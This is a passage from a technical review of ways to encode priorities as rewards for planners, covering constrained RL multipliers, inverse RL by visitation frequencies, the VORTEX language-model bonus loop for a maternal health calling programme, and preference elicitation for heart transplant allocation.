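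*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that endless adjustment of this kind meets the targets in the long run under fairly mild conditions, with a loss that shrinks with the step size. But the software can't always stop and keep the last multiplier. In the paper's example, an agent moves between three places and must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them. No set of fixed rewards for being in each place guarantees this. The calling example has the same problem if the target for B is 1.5 calls a week. A bonus below 0.05 gives B one call, and a bonus just above it gives B two. At exactly 0.05 two mothers tie, and the reward doesn't determine how often to choose each.

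Guessing the weights by hand works badly when there are several targets. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Roy, Girgis and colleagues trained a video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden ground 99% of the time and keeping some energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement. With the first two requirements, only 2 of the 49 combinations met both and still let the character do its main task well. With all three, none of the 343 did. In their method, the designer states only the percentages, and the software adjusts a multiplier for each.

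A multiplier grows without limit if no policy can reach the target, and a target that is only slow to reach can still make the multiplier large enough to destabilise training. Roy and colleagues therefore rescale the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main task add up to one. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) adds that noisy measurements can make multipliers unstable. This is a bigger concern for a target about listening, which varies by chance, than for one about calls, which the planner controls.

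*Constraints as Rewards* (2025), a study of robots, drops the main reward and builds the whole objective from constraints. This would be a mistake for a calling programme whose only constraint is a target share. In the example, calling the two mothers in each group who benefit least also gives B half of the calls, but the total benefit is 0.70.

Another option is to leave the rewards alone and enforce the share when choosing whom to call. *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) suggests that when a group is below its minimum, the planner should pick the arm in that group with the highest index. In the example, this selects the same four mothers as the bonus. The two methods would differ if, in some later week, the best two mothers in group B would gain only 0.12 and 0.05. The rule would still give B two calls, for a total of 1.07, while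 a bonus of 0.1 would give B one call, for a total of 1.32. The rule suits a manager who has promised a certain share, and the bonus suits one who wants to give a group extra weight only if that doesn't lower the total too much.

### From group shares to visitation frequencies

A group's share of calls is one kind of *visitation frequency*, which measures how often a policy leads to a given state or action. If a mother listens in six weeks out of ten, her visitation frequency for listening is 0.6. A *feature visitation frequency* is the same measure for a characteristic. One example is the fraction of all calls that go to low-income mothers. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that a policy's average reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the visitation frequency. Raising the reward for a state or action therefore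 makes the planner favor policies that lead to it more often.

Researchers first used this fact to imitate experts. According to *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020), Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed in 2004 that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of features. Gleave and Toyer explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a learner matching the expert's average feature counts then earns the same reward as the expert, even if it doesn't know the weights.

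Many sets of weights can lead to the same counts. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues resolved this by choosing the most random behaviour that still matches the expert's counts. The weights are then the Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) shows that the software adjusts each weight in proportion to the gap between the expert's count and the current policy's count. This is the same adjustment as for group B's bonus, with the expert's behaviour supplying the target.

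The expert's demonstrations affect this calculation only through the target counts, so a person who can state the counts doesn't need to demonstrate anything. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, built a method that accepts either demonstrations or a target distribution over states that someone has written down. It measures the mismatch with a *divergence*, a number that is zero when two distributions are the same and positive when they differ. The method repeats four steps:

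1. Train a policy on the current reward, with an extra incentive to act randomly.
2. Estimate how often the policy visits each state.
3. Compare these frequencies with the target.
4. Change the rewards to reduce the divergence.

The paper's main theorem gives an exact formula for the last step. A state's reward goes up if simulated runs that visit it also tend to visit states that are visited too rarely. A state can therefore gain reward because it leads to such states, even if the policy already visits the state itself often enough.

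In one f-IRL test, the target was equal time everywhere in a square room, with the agent starting in a corner. The learned reward rose with distance from that corner, because distant places are harder to reach. Equal time therefore required unequal rewards, just as WHIRL had to give larger reward gaps to mothers who respond weakly. In another test, a simulated robot arm had to keep its fingertip near one goal or divide its time between two, and f-IRL came closer to the target distributions than the established methods. Both tests are very different from a health programme, where thousands of people share a budget. Nobody could set a target for every combination of their states, so a manager has to set targets for a few groups instead.

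Some targets can't come from any fixed reward, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' example suggests. Zahavy and colleagues prove this: every fixed reward has a best policy that uses no randomness, but some targets require randomness. They instead change the reward each round and average the resulting policies. In Abbeel and Ng's original algorithm, for example, each round's reward is the target frequency minus the current frequency. *Occupation-Measure Mean-Field Control* (2026) proves that the remaining error of a similar procedure shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds if the objective is convex and smooth.

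f-IRL can use a fixed reward because its policy is random by design. WHIRL's soft selection has the same advantage during fitting. In both cases, the shares may change if someone later gives the learned reward to a planner that always picks the highest scores.

### VORTEX: bonuses proposed by a language model

Managers often have only a rough idea of the share they want. Xiong and Tambe (2025), in *VORTEX*, designed a system for requests such as a slight preference for low-income mothers. It keeps the programme's existing reward, whose total they call the task utility, and adds a second objective, the divergence between the actual shares of calls and the preferred ones. With a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the combined objective is

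w × utility − (1 − w) × divergence

To give this objective to an ordinary planner, they replace the divergence with a bonus for each call. For a group with a given current share and preferred share, their appendix derives

bonus = −(1 − w) / (w × total calls) × f′(current share / preferred share)

Here *f* is the function that defines the divergence, and f′ is its slope. For the most common choice, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, f′(u) is log u + 1. If low-income mothers get 22% of the calls and the target is 50%, the logarithm is −0.82 for them and 0.44 for high-income mothers, so the minus sign gives low-income mothers the larger bonus. The "+ 1" is the same for both groups, so it has no effect when the planner uses all its calls.

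A manager would struggle to choose *w*. In Xiong and Tambe's simulation, which has 20,000 calls, equal weights would make the bonuses differ by only 0.00006. A difference of 0.03, the size their language model chose in one run, requires a *w* of about 0.002. They avoid the problem by having a language model propose the bonuses directly, in a loop with four steps:

1. The language model receives a prompt with the request and proposes a bonus or penalty for each characteristic, such as low income or older age. A mother's bonus is the sum for her characteristics.
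2. The existing planner adds the bonuses to the old reward, works out a policy and runs it in a simulation.
3. A program or a second call to a language model compares the utility and the group's share of calls with the previous round, and writes feedback in words. One example notes that utility fell by 1.7 while coverage rose by 5.5 percentage points, and suggests a larger bonus for patients under 25.
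4. The system appends the feedback to the prompt and starts again.

The manager writes the original request and can ask for another run if she dislikes the result. She never sees a weight.

### Do VORTEX's theorems hold?

Xiong and Tambe present theorems that the bonus is equivalent to the combined objective and that the loop converges to a *Pareto-optimal* policy, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. Both theorems need correction or stronger assumptions.

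The main text makes two mistakes that are easy to fix. It leaves out the minus sign in the formula for the bonus, so read literally, the formula would reward the planner for calling the group that already gets too many calls. It also adds the bonus whether or not a mother gets a call, so the bonuses would add up to the same total under every policy and have no effect. The appendix and the prompt include the minus sign and restrict the bonus to mothers who get a call.

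The equivalence is only approximate because the bonus comes from the slope of the divergence at the current shares, and that slope changes as the shares change. In the example with groups A and B, suppose the target is half of the calls each and B's bonus is 0.1 × log(A's share / B's share). When B has one call in four, the bonus is 0.11, which is enough to give B a second call. The shares are then equal, so the bonus drops to zero and B loses the second call. The planner will alternate between these two allocations forever unless the software averages over rounds or changes the bonus more gradually.

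Another theorem states that every Pareto-optimal policy is the best one for some weight *w*, but this requires a convex set of achievable results. Suppose a programme can choose among three policies with utilities of 10, 4 and 0 and divergences of 10, 5 and 0. The second policy is Pareto-optimal, but *w* would have to be at least 5/9 for it to beat the third and at most 5/11 for it to beat the first, so no weight makes it the best. If the programme can also use the first policy half of the time and the third the other half, it gets a utility of 5 and a divergence of at most 5, which is better than the second policy. The theorem therefore holds for planners that can mix policies, apart from special cases at weights of exactly 0 and 1, but a planner that always calls the mothers with the highest index doesn't mix them.

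More seriously, the convergence theorem relies on the search stopping where a small change in the bonus no longer improves the combined objective. But small changes usually don't affect who gets a call, which is why WHIRL needed soft selection. With a bonus of 0.3 in the example, B gets three calls and the total benefit is 1.25. A slightly larger or smaller bonus changes nothing, so the search could stop there, although giving B two calls would be better for both the total and the equal-shares target. A lemma in the appendix assumes that the whole problem is convex, which would rule this out, but the assumption is missing from the theorem and doesn't hold in cases like this one. The proof also assumes that a larger bonus raises the base utility, but a bonus can only lower the base utility from its maximum or leave it the same.

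Finally, the theorem assumes that the verbal feedback is, on average, an accurate estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the bonuses should change. Xiong and Tambe's log gives reason to doubt this. The request was to favour older mothers, and the prompt set a target of 50% of calls. The language model proposed +0.02 for older mothers and −0.01 for younger ones, which raised the older mothers' share from 47.6% to 53.3%. The feedback included both a statement that the target had been met and a recommendation to increase the bonus to reach 50%. The model then proposed the same numbers again. In this second round, the share rose to 54.0% and the utility fell by 14.2 points, so those differences must be noise in the simulation. VORTEX may still be a useful way to search for bonuses, but the case for it has to rest on its results.

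### What the simulation shows

Xiong and Tambe simulated 800 mothers in eight equal groups, defined by high or low income, high or low education, and older or younger age. The planner could call 400 mothers a week for 50 weeks. The base reward for each mother was 0.8 in a week when she was engaged with the programme and 0.2 otherwise. With this reward alone, low-income mothers got 22% of the calls, or about 88 a week. Adding bonuses in their favour raised their share to 75%, or about 300 a week. Requests to favour five other groups also moved calls in the intended direction. Over five rounds, VORTEX's utility was steadier than the Decision-Language Model's, which replaces the whole reward.

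The base policy favours high-income mothers because the effect of a call lasts longer for them. According to the published transition probabilities, a call raises a low-income mother's chance of being engaged the next week at least as much as that of a high-income mother of the same age and education. But among older, well-educated mothers who don't get a call, those with high incomes have a 0.5 chance of being engaged if they were engaged the week before and a 0.1 chance if they weren't. For those with low incomes, the chances are 0.4 and 0.2. Engagement therefore carries over more for the high-income mothers, which raises their Whittle index.

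Every bonus lowered the weekly utility from its base level of about 432. Xiong and Tambe plot the lower values without stating them, but the transition probabilities are enough to estimate them. In the long run, Whittle's rule with the base reward gives low-income mothers 22% of the calls and yields a weekly utility of about 433, which agrees well with the reported results. Raising their share to 75% lowers the utility by 3%, to about 420, and the number of mothers engaged in a typical week from 456 to about 433. This is a small loss for such a large shift, though the simulated programme can call half of its mothers every week, while ARMMAN could call one in thirty.

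By the same calculation, reaching 75% takes a difference of roughly 0.10 to 0.13 between the bonuses for low and high income. The published prompt recommends values between −0.02 and 0.02, and the largest difference this allows would bring the share to only about 36%, so the language model probably used larger values than recommended in that run. More than tripling a group's calls also goes beyond the slight preference requested. The people who wrote the prompt chose the 50% target and the recommended range, so much of the interpretation of "slight" was theirs rather than the manager's.

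A bonus for a whole group also leaves the ranking within the group unchanged. By this calculation, older low-income mothers with little education get no calls before or after the change, because they have the lowest index among low-income mothers. WHIRL instead spreads calls over the whole target category.

### A bonus for the call or a reward for the result?

VORTEX adds its bonus when a mother gets a call. A planner could instead receive a higher reward when a mother in the favoured group listens. In the simplest case, the Whittle index is the discount factor times the effect of a call times the gap in reward between listening and not listening, and the higher reward widens that gap.

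The bonus adds to the index, even in the general case, because a bonus for calling a mother cancels an equal reward for not calling her. A higher reward for listening multiplies the effect of the call. If a call makes no difference to a mother, she will get one only if the bonus is large enough, however high the reward for listening.

In the example with groups A and B, multiplying the reward for B by anything between 1.2 and 2.67 gives B two calls, as a moderate bonus does. The two methods differ most for B's fourth mother, who gains only 0.05 from a call. A bonus of just over 0.45 gets her a call ahead of the A mother who would gain 0.50. To get the same result by multiplying, the reward for her listening would have to be more than ten times as large.

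The choice should depend on what the manager's target measures. If it is a share of calls, the multiplier applies to calls and becomes a bonus, while if it is a share of engaged weeks, the multiplier applies to those weeks and becomes a higher reward for listening. In the long-run calculation for VORTEX's simulation, low-income mothers get 22% of the calls under the base policy but account for 35% of the engaged weeks. After the change, they get 75% of the calls and account for 65% of the engaged weeks. Even if they got every call, they would account for only 84% of the engaged weeks, so a target of 90% of engaged weeks would be impossible.

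Both options can have side effects. A bonus for calling mothers who have stopped listening reduces the reward the planner loses when a mother stops, because it can then earn the bonus by calling her. The planner will therefore do less to keep such mothers listening in the first place.

Targets about results can even reverse the order in which people within a group are selected. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, study yes-or-no decisions such as loans. They prove that the best compromises between the decision-maker's utility and fairness between groups always use a separate cutoff for each group, based on how likely people are to succeed. The best rule selects people above the cutoff if fairness concerns how many people in each group are selected, but sometimes selects those below it if fairness concerns how much people benefit. This can happen when a target for equal results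 penalises good results in the better-off group so heavily that they count against the policy. The planner then meets the target partly by giving that group's help to the people who will gain least from it.

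## Can experts choose between whole-population outcomes instead of individual cases?

The manager has to come up with a number to give even a rough target share. It is simpler for her to compare the overall results of two policies and pick the better one. Each choice shows a little about how much she values each result, and a computer can work out weights that fit all her choices.

### Choosing between classifiers

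In *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019) developed this idea for classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes. They called it *metric elicitation*. Their example is a doctor who wants software that detects cancer. Such software misses some cancers and raises some false alarms. The doctor knows the consequences of both mistakes but would struggle to say how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. She can still compare two classifiers by their overall rates of right and wrong diagnoses, without looking at individual patients.

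The method assumes that the doctor's score for a classifier is *a* times the share of patients it correctly diagnoses with cancer plus *b* times the share it correctly clears. Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters, and the best classifier diagnoses cancer when its estimated chance is at least *b*/(*a* + *b*). If detecting a cancer is worth nine times as much as clearing a healthy patient, the cutoff is 10%. Finding the doctor's weights therefore means finding the cutoff she prefers.

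As the cutoff moves, her score rises to a single peak and then falls. The algorithm divides the range of possible ratios into four parts, asks her to compare the best classifiers for neighbouring points, and keeps the half that contains the peak. Hiranandani and colleagues express the ratio as an angle between 0 and 90 degrees, and seven rounds of four questions narrow it to about one degree. They prove that the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision, and that no algorithm can improve on this rate. With a simulated doctor, the recovered weights were within 0.01 of the true ones.

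Real doctors make mistakes when two classifiers are almost equally good. If a doctor may answer wrongly whenever the two scores differ by less than some small margin, the error in the weights grows with the square root of that margin. Shrinking the margin a hundredfold makes the weights only ten times more accurate, because the score is nearly flat around its peak and quite different cutoffs score almost the same there. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) extends the method to scores that include fairness between groups, and reports a preliminary study in which the method recovered real users' preferences about cancer diagnosis.

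### Halving the range of weights

The same search works for heart allocation. Zilberstein and colleagues put each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. Years of life gained per donor heart range from 5 to 22, and one-year survival among patients without a transplant ranges from 50% to 100%, so a tenth of the scale is 1.7 years for the first outcome and 5 percentage points for the second.

Suppose only these two outcomes matter, with weight *w* on years of life and 1 − *w* on survival. Option A is better by *a* on the years-of-life scale, and Option B is better by *b* on the survival scale. A participant prefers A if w × a is greater than (1 − w) × b, or equivalently if *w* is greater than b/(a + b). The software can choose *a* and *b* so that this threshold falls in the middle of the range of weights that are still possible. In this invented example, the participant's true weight is 0.57.

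| Question | Extra years per heart under A | Extra survival under B | Dividing line | Answer | Remaining range for *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 5.0 points | 0.5 | A | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 15.0 points | 0.75 | B | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 8.3 points | 0.625 | B | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 6.4 points | 0.5625 | A | 0.5625 to 0.625 |

Four answers reduce the range to a sixteenth, and ten would reduce it to less than a thousandth. But the questions get harder. In the fourth, the two options differ by only 0.002 in the participant's utility. If she picked B by mistake, the remaining range would be 0.5 to 0.5625, which excludes her true weight, and no later answer could restore it. A practical method therefore needs a "too close to call" button and some tolerance for wrong answers.

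### Why not ask which patient characteristics matter?

The current US lung allocation policy ranks patients by a weighted sum of their characteristics, and the national transplant network is developing a similar policy for hearts. The network based the lung weights partly on a survey that anyone could take, using a method called the *analytic hierarchy process*. Participants saw two characteristics, such as blood type and distance from the donor, and decided which should count for more if all else were equal.

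*Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* criticises this method because many of the characteristics are correlated, so all else is rarely equal, and because comparing every pair would take too long. Participants may also have a stake in the answer, because small rural hospitals gain and large urban ones lose when organs travel further.

Zilberstein and colleagues object that comparing two patients conflates means with ends, and the same objection applies to these weights. A participant who gives distance a low weight may not care about travel, or may believe that long journeys rarely damage a heart. We can't tell which from the weight alone, so a computer has no objective to use in searching for a better ranking.

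Zilberstein and colleagues' own survey covers six outcomes: years of life, waiting-list survival, the share of patients who get a transplant within a year, the transplant rates of two disadvantaged groups, and the distance hearts travel. A participant's *utility* for a policy is the weighted sum of its six scores. In the question described earlier, Option B had better survival and Option A gave more transplants to disadvantaged communities. Using the study's average weights, A has a utility of about 0.28 and B about 0.36.

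### How many questions does it take?

A weighted sum is a strong assumption because it rules out, for example, a participant who cares about equity only until the gap between groups is small. Zilberstein and colleagues justify it partly with a theorem about utilities that are merely *monotone*, meaning that a better result on any outcome never makes a policy worse. The theorem shows that finding the best outcome profile for just two people with such utilities can require a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

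The proof uses profiles that do well on exactly half of the outcomes and score zero on the rest. None of these is better than another on every outcome, so knowing that someone accepts one doesn't help predict whether she accepts the others. Two people may each accept many profiles, yet finding one they both accept can require checking nearly every profile. With 20 outcomes there are 184,756 such profiles. With the study's six outcomes there are only 20, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a more flexible utility was infeasible.

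Learning a linear utility takes far fewer questions. Each question has three possible answers, so *n* questions can distinguish at most 3 to the power *n* sets of weights. With six outcomes and a precision of 0.05, there are very roughly 20 to the power 5, or 3.2 million, sets. Distinguishing them takes at least 14 questions, or 22 if nobody answers "too close to call". In general, the minimum grows with the number of outcomes times the logarithm of the precision.

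Zilberstein and colleagues' algorithm has two phases. The first is a *cutting-plane* method, which extends the halving in the table to six dimensions. It keeps track of the region of weights that fit the answers so far and finds a point near its centre. It then creates two profiles that are equally good under the weights at that point and differ in the direction where the region is widest. Whichever profile the participant picks, her answer cuts off a large part of the region. This works well at first but can stall, and nobody can predict how many questions it will need, so the algorithm switches to the second phase after 30 questions.

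The second phase, *sieving*, looks for the participant's favourite profile. The survey uses only profiles whose six squared scores add up to 1. Among these, a person with a linear utility prefers the one whose scores are proportional to her weights, so finding her favourite reveals her weights. The algorithm starts from a grid of millions of profiles and discards those the first phase ruled out. It then has her rank a small random sample through pairwise choices and uses the ranking to discard more. This works because, with a linear utility, if she accepts 5 points less survival for 1.7 more years in one pair, she would accept the same trade in any other. On average, each round removes at least half of the remaining profiles. The expected number of questions is guaranteed to stay within a limit that grows a little faster than the square of the number of outcomes.

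In simulations with six outcomes, sieving alone needed more than 100 questions for high precision, and the cutting-plane method alone needed up to about 50. Combining the two took fewer questions than either alone. An algorithm by Ge and colleagues was about as fast as the combined method, but when the simulated participant made mistakes, the combined method's weights had 30% less error.

Mistakes are a particular danger in sieving because one elimination can depend on many answers, and their errors add up. Zilberstein and colleagues limit how heavily an elimination can rely on earlier answers. Even so, at the highest noise level they tested, the error in the weights was as high as 0.35, compared with a target of 0.05. If the weights are pictured as an arrow, an error of 0.35 means it points about 20 degrees off, while an error of 0.05 means about 3 degrees. The 0.05 guarantee applies only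 to participants who answer consistently.

### What 26 participants chose

Zilberstein and colleagues sent the survey to members of academic communities. Twenty-six people finished it, answering 40 questions on average (range 17 to 74). Another 22 gave up, after about eight questions on average. Of the 26 who finished, 14 had a doctorate, 16 were 35 or younger, and 15 lived in the northeastern United States. The paper compares the sample size to the number of large US transplant centres, but it doesn't report that any participant worked at one or was waiting for a heart. The survey tests the method and can't show what surgeons or patients want.

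The table gives the average weights, which add up to 1, and how much they varied between participants.

| Outcome | Scale | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 5 to 22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 50% to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant within a year | 40% to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 20% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
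| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 20% to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Distance travelled per heart | 0 to 1,000 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The weights are hard to interpret without the scales, but together they imply that one more year of life per heart is worth about 4 points of waiting-list survival, 15 points of the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities, or 540 miles of travel. Showing participants these figures and asking whether they agree would be a useful check on the survey.

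Participants' weights differed a lot. For patients who are hard to match because of their blood type or antibodies, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so a few participants must have cared about these patients far more than the rest did. Averaging the weights finds the policy with the highest average utility across participants, but other ways of combining conflicting views would give different results.

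To test the weights, each participant answered ten more randomly chosen questions. The linear utility predicted 75.8% of the answers, and 80% when the researchers left out answers of "too close to call". Guessing would get half of the remaining questions right, so the weights clearly do better than chance, but they still get one answer in five wrong. The paper also reports 93.6% agreement with a tolerance of 0.1, which counts a wrong prediction as correct if the predicted difference in utility is small. This tolerance is generous, since the two options in the earlier example differ by only 0.08 under the average weights, and either answer would have counted as correct.

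Zilberstein and colleagues also checked whether language models could predict the answers better than the linear utility, since they aren't limited to weighted sums. Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in writing. The models received these explanations and the earlier answers, and in one version they also received the linear utility's prediction. The best model predicted 79.2% of the test answers correctly, compared with 82.3% for the linear utility.

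This result modestly supports a linear utility. The test had 130 questions, so the difference is four answers. Two of the three language models were small, and a language model can fail to find a pattern that exists. A more direct test would fit the same answers with a utility that has diminishing returns and check whether it predicts better than the linear one.

### What do the ratios of 0.66 and 0.95 measure?

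Zilberstein and colleagues used the average weights as the objective and computed the best possible allocation of hearts from January to March 2019, given full knowledge of which patients and donors would arrive. They then trained a neural network to imitate those decisions without that knowledge, and simulated its policy on the real arrivals from April to December 2019. They compared this policy with the current US policy, a "greedy" policy that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in years of life, and the best allocation in hindsight.

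| | Current policy | Greedy | Optimised | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
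| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility with the average weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Ratio to the best in hindsight | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The last row, which the paper calls a *competitive ratio*, is the policy's utility divided by the utility of the best allocation in hindsight. A ratio of 0.95 means the optimised policy achieves 95% of the utility possible with full knowledge of the future. Both utilities use the weights from the survey, so the ratio measures how well the software maximised the utility defined by those weights. It would be just as high if the weights misrepresented what people want.

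The ratios also depend on where the scales start, so the current policy's 0.66 should not be read as "two-thirds as good". The published weights and ranges reproduce the four utilities in the table, with distance counted as a penalty. If every scale started at zero and each additional year or percentage point kept its value, nobody's preference between two policies would change. But the ratio would rise from 0.66 to about 0.84 for the current policy, and to about 0.97 for the optimised policy.

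This problem doesn't arise if we measure how much of the gap between the current policy and the best one in hindsight a new policy closes. The optimised policy closes 84% of it and the greedy policy 77%. So a policy that needs no survey achieves most of the improvement, because years of life have the largest weight and the current policy does badly on them. The survey adds a better balance. Compared with the greedy policy, the optimised policy loses about 0.1 years per heart but raises the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities by more than five points.

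The optimised policy beats the current one on every outcome except distance, so almost any set of weights would favour it. The simulation is a bigger source of doubt than the weights. It uses a statistical model of survival to estimate the years gained from transplants that never took place. If the policies choose patients using the same predictions, as the description suggests, they will tend to pick patients whose gain the model overestimates, and the simulation will count the overestimate as a success.

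### When does a utility over outcomes become a reward?

Planners like ARMMAN's need a reward for each step, not a score for a whole policy. For some outcomes the conversion is easy. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, study policies whose outcomes are expected totals, such as the total years of life gained or the total weeks of listening. A weighted sum of expected totals is itself an expected total:

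w₁ × E[Σ r₁] + w₂ × E[Σ r₂] = E[Σ (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)]

The reward for each step is therefore w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. Suppose a manager thinks that 100 more weeks of listening by high-risk mothers are as good as 250 more weeks by low-risk mothers. The planner should then get a reward of 2.5 when a high-risk mother listens and 1 when a low-risk mother does.

Shao and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows only slightly faster than the number of outcomes. Their algorithm measures how much better one policy is than another by mixing the better one with a chance of doing nothing. For example, the user might choose between policy B for certain and a 60% chance of policy A with a 40% chance of doing nothing. If she can't decide, B is worth about 60% of A. The method is mathematically elegant, but it would be strange to ask a surgeon to consider a 40% chance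 of no transplants at all.

They also explain why asking a user to compare single runs works poorly. A user who sees one run of each policy can't tell a policy that randomly produces very good or very bad runs from one that is consistently mediocre. The user needs to see averages, or a few typical runs with their probabilities.

The conversion gets harder when an outcome is a ratio. The transplant rate for disadvantaged communities is still easy to convert if the policy doesn't affect who joins the waiting list, because each transplant then adds the same amount to the rate. But for the survival rate among patients without a transplant, the policy determines which patients are counted. Suppose 100 patients are waiting, 60 get a heart, and 30 of the other 40 survive the year, a rate of 75%. If one more heart arrives and goes to a patient who would have survived anyway, 29 of the remaining 39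 survive. The rate falls to 74.4%, although nobody is worse off.

No fixed reward for each survivor can reproduce this rate in general, but a reward that depends on the best achievable rate can. Hiranandani and colleagues use the fact that maximising a ratio is equivalent to multiplying its denominator by the best achievable ratio, subtracting the result from its numerator, and maximising the difference. If the best achievable survival rate is 77.5%, the reward should be 0.225 for each patient who survives without a transplant and −0.775 for each who dies without one. Calculating this reward requires the best rate, which isn't known in advance, so the software has to start with an estimate, optimise, and update the estimate. Zilberstein and colleagues avoid this problem by having the network imitate whole allocations instead of maximising a reward at each step.

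Measures of inequality are harder still. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) consider a public defender's office in California that can pay for some clients' rides to court. With a budget of about $80,000, choosing the clients for whom each dollar does the most good would mean spending $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tend to live further from the courthouse. Their proposed utility function subtracts a penalty for the gap between each group's spending per person and the overall average. An extra dollar for a group reduces the penalty while the group is below the average and increases it once the group is above, so the dollar's value depends on everyone else's rides. They therefore choose all the rides together with a linear program, a standard method for optimising under constraints.

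### The case for asking about individual decisions

Outcome profiles can miss values other than the claim of whoever has waited longest. In a tentative survey about heart allocation, participants gave 13.9% of the weight to whether a patient had been a living organ donor. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* argues that the weight should be zero for a fixed group of patients, though a positive weight might encourage more people to donate. Many participants may have felt that someone who gave away a kidney deserves priority. A question about two patients would reveal that belief, but none of the six outcomes in Zilberstein and colleagues' survey would reflect it.

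This is part of a wider dispute about *consequentialism*, roughly the view that only outcomes matter. In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) think it is a powerful basis for criticising common definitions of fairness, but warn that uncertainty, subjectivity and the problem of adding up different people's interests can make it impractical as a guide to action.

The utility can include some values about decisions. In Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' example, a ride has value even if the client would have come to court anyway, and both rides and court appearances are worth more if the client often encounters the police. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) likewise defines utility by how often each combination of decision and outcome occurs in each group. This answers the objection in principle, because a designer can reward the decision itself. But the designer has to know which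 decisions people care about, and asking about individual cases is a good way to find out.

Clinicians may also have information that the model lacks. Since a 2018 reform gave higher priority to heart patients with a certain kind of balloon pump, the share of transplant patients who had one has risen from 7.0% to 24.9%. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* regards this mainly as gaming, but acknowledges that doctors may be correcting for a crude rule that misses some patients' urgency. An outcome survey can't supply the missing information, because its predicted results come from the same incomplete data.

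The two kinds of question therefore work best together, with outcome profiles used to set the weights and individual cases used to find missing values and bad predictions. A sensible way to test an optimised policy would be to show clinicians the patients it ranks very differently from the current policy and ask them why they disagree.

### Asking only the questions that matter

Zilberstein and colleagues' profiles are hypothetical, and many may be impossible to achieve. Participants considered survival rates from 50% to 100%, but all four policies in the simulation had rates between 87.3% and 87.6%. Survival has the second-largest weight, yet it changes the utility by less than 0.002 between policies. Participants spent much of their effort on trade-offs that the simulated policies don't involve.

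One alternative is to let people choose from a fixed set of policies. Zilberstein and colleagues cite two studies that do this, one by Yu and colleagues in 2020 and one by Vayanos and colleagues in 2026 on kidney exchange. Every policy in the set is feasible, at least according to the simulator, and the questions can stop once one policy is clearly the favourite, even if the weights are still uncertain. But the answers are less useful when the set changes. Zilberstein and colleagues want weights that remain valid when donor supply or medical practice changes, and the hypothetical questions make sense for that purpose.

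Another option is to choose questions according to the decision they will inform. Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, do this for two drug treatments for Parkinson's disease, levodopa and dopamine agonists. Their questions describe 13 symptoms and side effects of a single patient, so this isn't population-level feedback, but the method for choosing questions could apply to it. They estimate the chance that a clinician would prefer a patient's result under one drug to a similar patient's result under the other. At each step, the software picks the question whose answer is expected to reduce the uncertainty about this chance the most, averaged over the patients who need treatment. It skips questions that would reveal something about the clinician's preferences but wouldn't help choose between the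 drugs.

Giordani and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 partly synthetic patients with a simulated clinician. When the drugs' effects differed moderately, the method's mean squared error after 80 questions was less than half that of the best competing method and less than a quarter of that from random questions. When the effects differed strongly, its error was a fifth of the best competing method's. When the effects were nearly the same, the method did no better than the established ones, though all of them did better than random questions.

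No real clinician has answered these questions yet, and comparing two lists of 13 symptoms may be harder for a person than for a simulation. The method also models one average clinician, so it can't represent disagreement among clinicians. Giordani and colleagues add that the learned preferences may be less accurate for groups that are rare among the target patients, because the software concentrates on questions that matter for most of them. In a public programme, the method could therefore learn least about trade-offs that affect small minorities.

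## Can a language model write the reward from a stated priority?

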